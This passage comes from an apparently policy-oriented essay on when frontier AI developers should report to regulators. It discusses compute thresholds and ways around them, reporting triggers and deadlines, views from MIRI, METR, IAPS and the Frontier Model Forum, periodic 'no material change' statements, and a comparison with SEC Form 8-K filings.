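A company could split one large run into several small ones. The Commerce Department's proposal covered any "training run" above 10²⁶ FLOP and defined training broadly, but it did not specify whether compute from successive stages counted toward one total. A company might have stopped at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, saved the model and called the rest a new run. A rule can prevent this by counting all the compute that has gone into a model.

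Adding up training compute still leaves gaps. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and spending unusually large amounts of compute on each answer. All the compute-based rules it surveyed impose duties based only on training compute, not on the compute a finished model uses.

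*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could break the approach. But it also notes that a model as capable as GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in computing per answer unless researchers first did substantial work on how to use it. That work is a change in method, so a trigger for new post-training or tools might catch it.

Fixed thresholds also become less effective over time. In its comments on the 2024 proposal, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2024 would take about 10²⁵ by December 2026. MIRI considered training compute the best measure available, though it cited o1 as evidence that the measure is imperfect.

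MIRI supported quarterly reports but worried that companies would start risky runs just after sending one. It proposed that they also send a notice, for example within one business week, whenever they decided on a large run that their last report had not mentioned. It also wanted cloud providers to report on customers below the threshold, since some might be splitting their work to avoid crossing it.

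A company can delay a test more easily than it can hide a training run. If it must report only after a bad result, it gains by testing late or not at all. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a legal duty to disclose results may deter some developers from rigorous testing, and suggest protecting companies from liability for what they report. A regulator could also count the reporting deadline from an event that leaves a record, such as the first day staff could use the model, and require a notice whether or not the tests were finished.

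The word "substantially" leaves the most room for argument. *Attaching requirements to model releases* points out that companies could stretch a threshold like "way more capable" without being brazen. One of its examples is a model more than a year ahead at the pace of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview probably would not have met that threshold, because the jump described in *Over eight months of progress in two* is less than a year. A fixed number of points above the last reported model would be harder to stretch, though a company could still keep a score down by making little effort to elicit the model's full ability.

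### Proposals from researchers and industry

Kolt and colleagues focus mainly on what companies should report and to whom. Companies would give governments details of current and planned training runs. They would share information about dangerous capabilities, near misses and safeguards with governments, independent experts, and those developers that contribute reports of their own. Kolt and colleagues argue that officials can't regulate risks they don't know about, that companies can learn from each other's failures, and that scrutiny gives companies an incentive to be cautious. They leave the timing open. Companies might report a set number of days before or after deployment, or when a model reaches a capability threshold, which is harder to define.

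In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose that companies write a risk report whenever they internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model. The report would argue why the deployment is safe. They reason that companies use their best models for weeks or months before any release, and that outsiders have few other ways to see the risks. To limit the work, a report would generally cover only the most capable or riskiest internal model, and a single format would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. Companies would give regulators details about threats from insiders in confidence.

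METR described the information outsiders need in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* in June 2025, but its position on timing is clearer from its 2026 study of four companies. METR designed the study to examine each company as a whole and to be repeated periodically, independently of releases. It wants the entire industry to adopt periodic assessments by outsiders. These assessments don't require anyone to decide whether a model is "substantially" better, but a model that staff begin using the day after one assessment won't be assessed until the next one.

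The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, is the most cautious about mandatory triggers. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that overly broad ones could bury serious warnings under trivial ones and discourage companies from volunteering early signs of trouble. It recommends specific definitions and deadlines that leave time for analysis. The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which would have to send the reports, so they have an interest in narrow rules.

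The warning is about incident reports, which could be very numerous. It applies less to reports on new leading models, since a 4.2-point rule would have produced five in 21 months. It applies fully to a trigger that requires a report for every change in tools. The point about deadlines is also a good reason to send a short notice first and the analysis later.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

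Even a good trigger leaves long gaps. Under the 4.2-point rule, overseers would have heard nothing for seven months between o3 in April 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. The frontier rose by only 3.2 points in that time, but overseers could not have known whether progress was slow or a company had stopped checking.

Let p be the chance of a jump during some period, and q the chance that the trigger catches a jump if there is one. Overseers hear nothing either because no jump happened, with probability 1 − p, or because the trigger missed one, with probability p(1 − q). Ignoring false alarms, the chance that silence hides a jump is

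p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

At the upper end of the estimated rate, the chance of a jump in a quarter, p, is 31%. If the trigger catches 80% of jumps, a quarter with no report lowers that chance to 8%. If it catches only 30%, the chance is still 24%, so overseers learn very little from the lack of a report. They also don't know q, the share of jumps the trigger catches, because it depends on how hard the company is looking.

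METR's study of four companies had a similar weakness. Any participant could withdraw without explanation until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have announced the withdrawal. All four stayed, but if a company were missing from a future round, readers couldn't tell whether it had declined to take part or had left after an awkward finding.

Each quarter, a company with nothing new to report could file a short statement of "no material change", so that overseers would learn more than they do from silence. The company would name the most capable model its staff use, list the dates and results of its latest standard tests beside those in its last full report, and confirm that no trigger had fired. A senior executive would sign the statement. Someone would have to run the tests to complete it, which would raise q. Overseers would easily notice a missing statement,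 and a false one would be much easier to punish than a failure to notice something.

The Commerce Department's proposal contained a simpler version. After reporting a large training run or computing cluster, a company with nothing further to declare would have had to email an "affirmation of no applicable activities" in each of the next seven quarters. It could then have stopped until it had something to report, which would have made silence ambiguous again. The affirmation also covered only plans and hardware above the thresholds, so OpenAI could probably have sent one truthfully while training o1.

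American securities law similarly combines scheduled reports with reports triggered by events. Companies with publicly traded shares file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They must also announce major events on a separate form, generally within four business days, according to the SEC's *Form 8-K*. The SEC tells investors that companies must not hold these notices for the next periodic report.

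The comparison is imperfect because the form lists its triggering events, such as signing an important contract, and most of them are easier to date than a rise in capability. The schedule for regular reports may also change. Quarterly reports have been compulsory for more than half a century, but on 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Unveils Plan to Let Companies Move to Semiannual Reports* (2026).

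For AI, how much such a change would delay news of a jump would depend on the share of jumps the triggers caught. Moving from quarterly to half-yearly reports would add only nine more days on average if they caught 80%, but about a month if they caught 30%.
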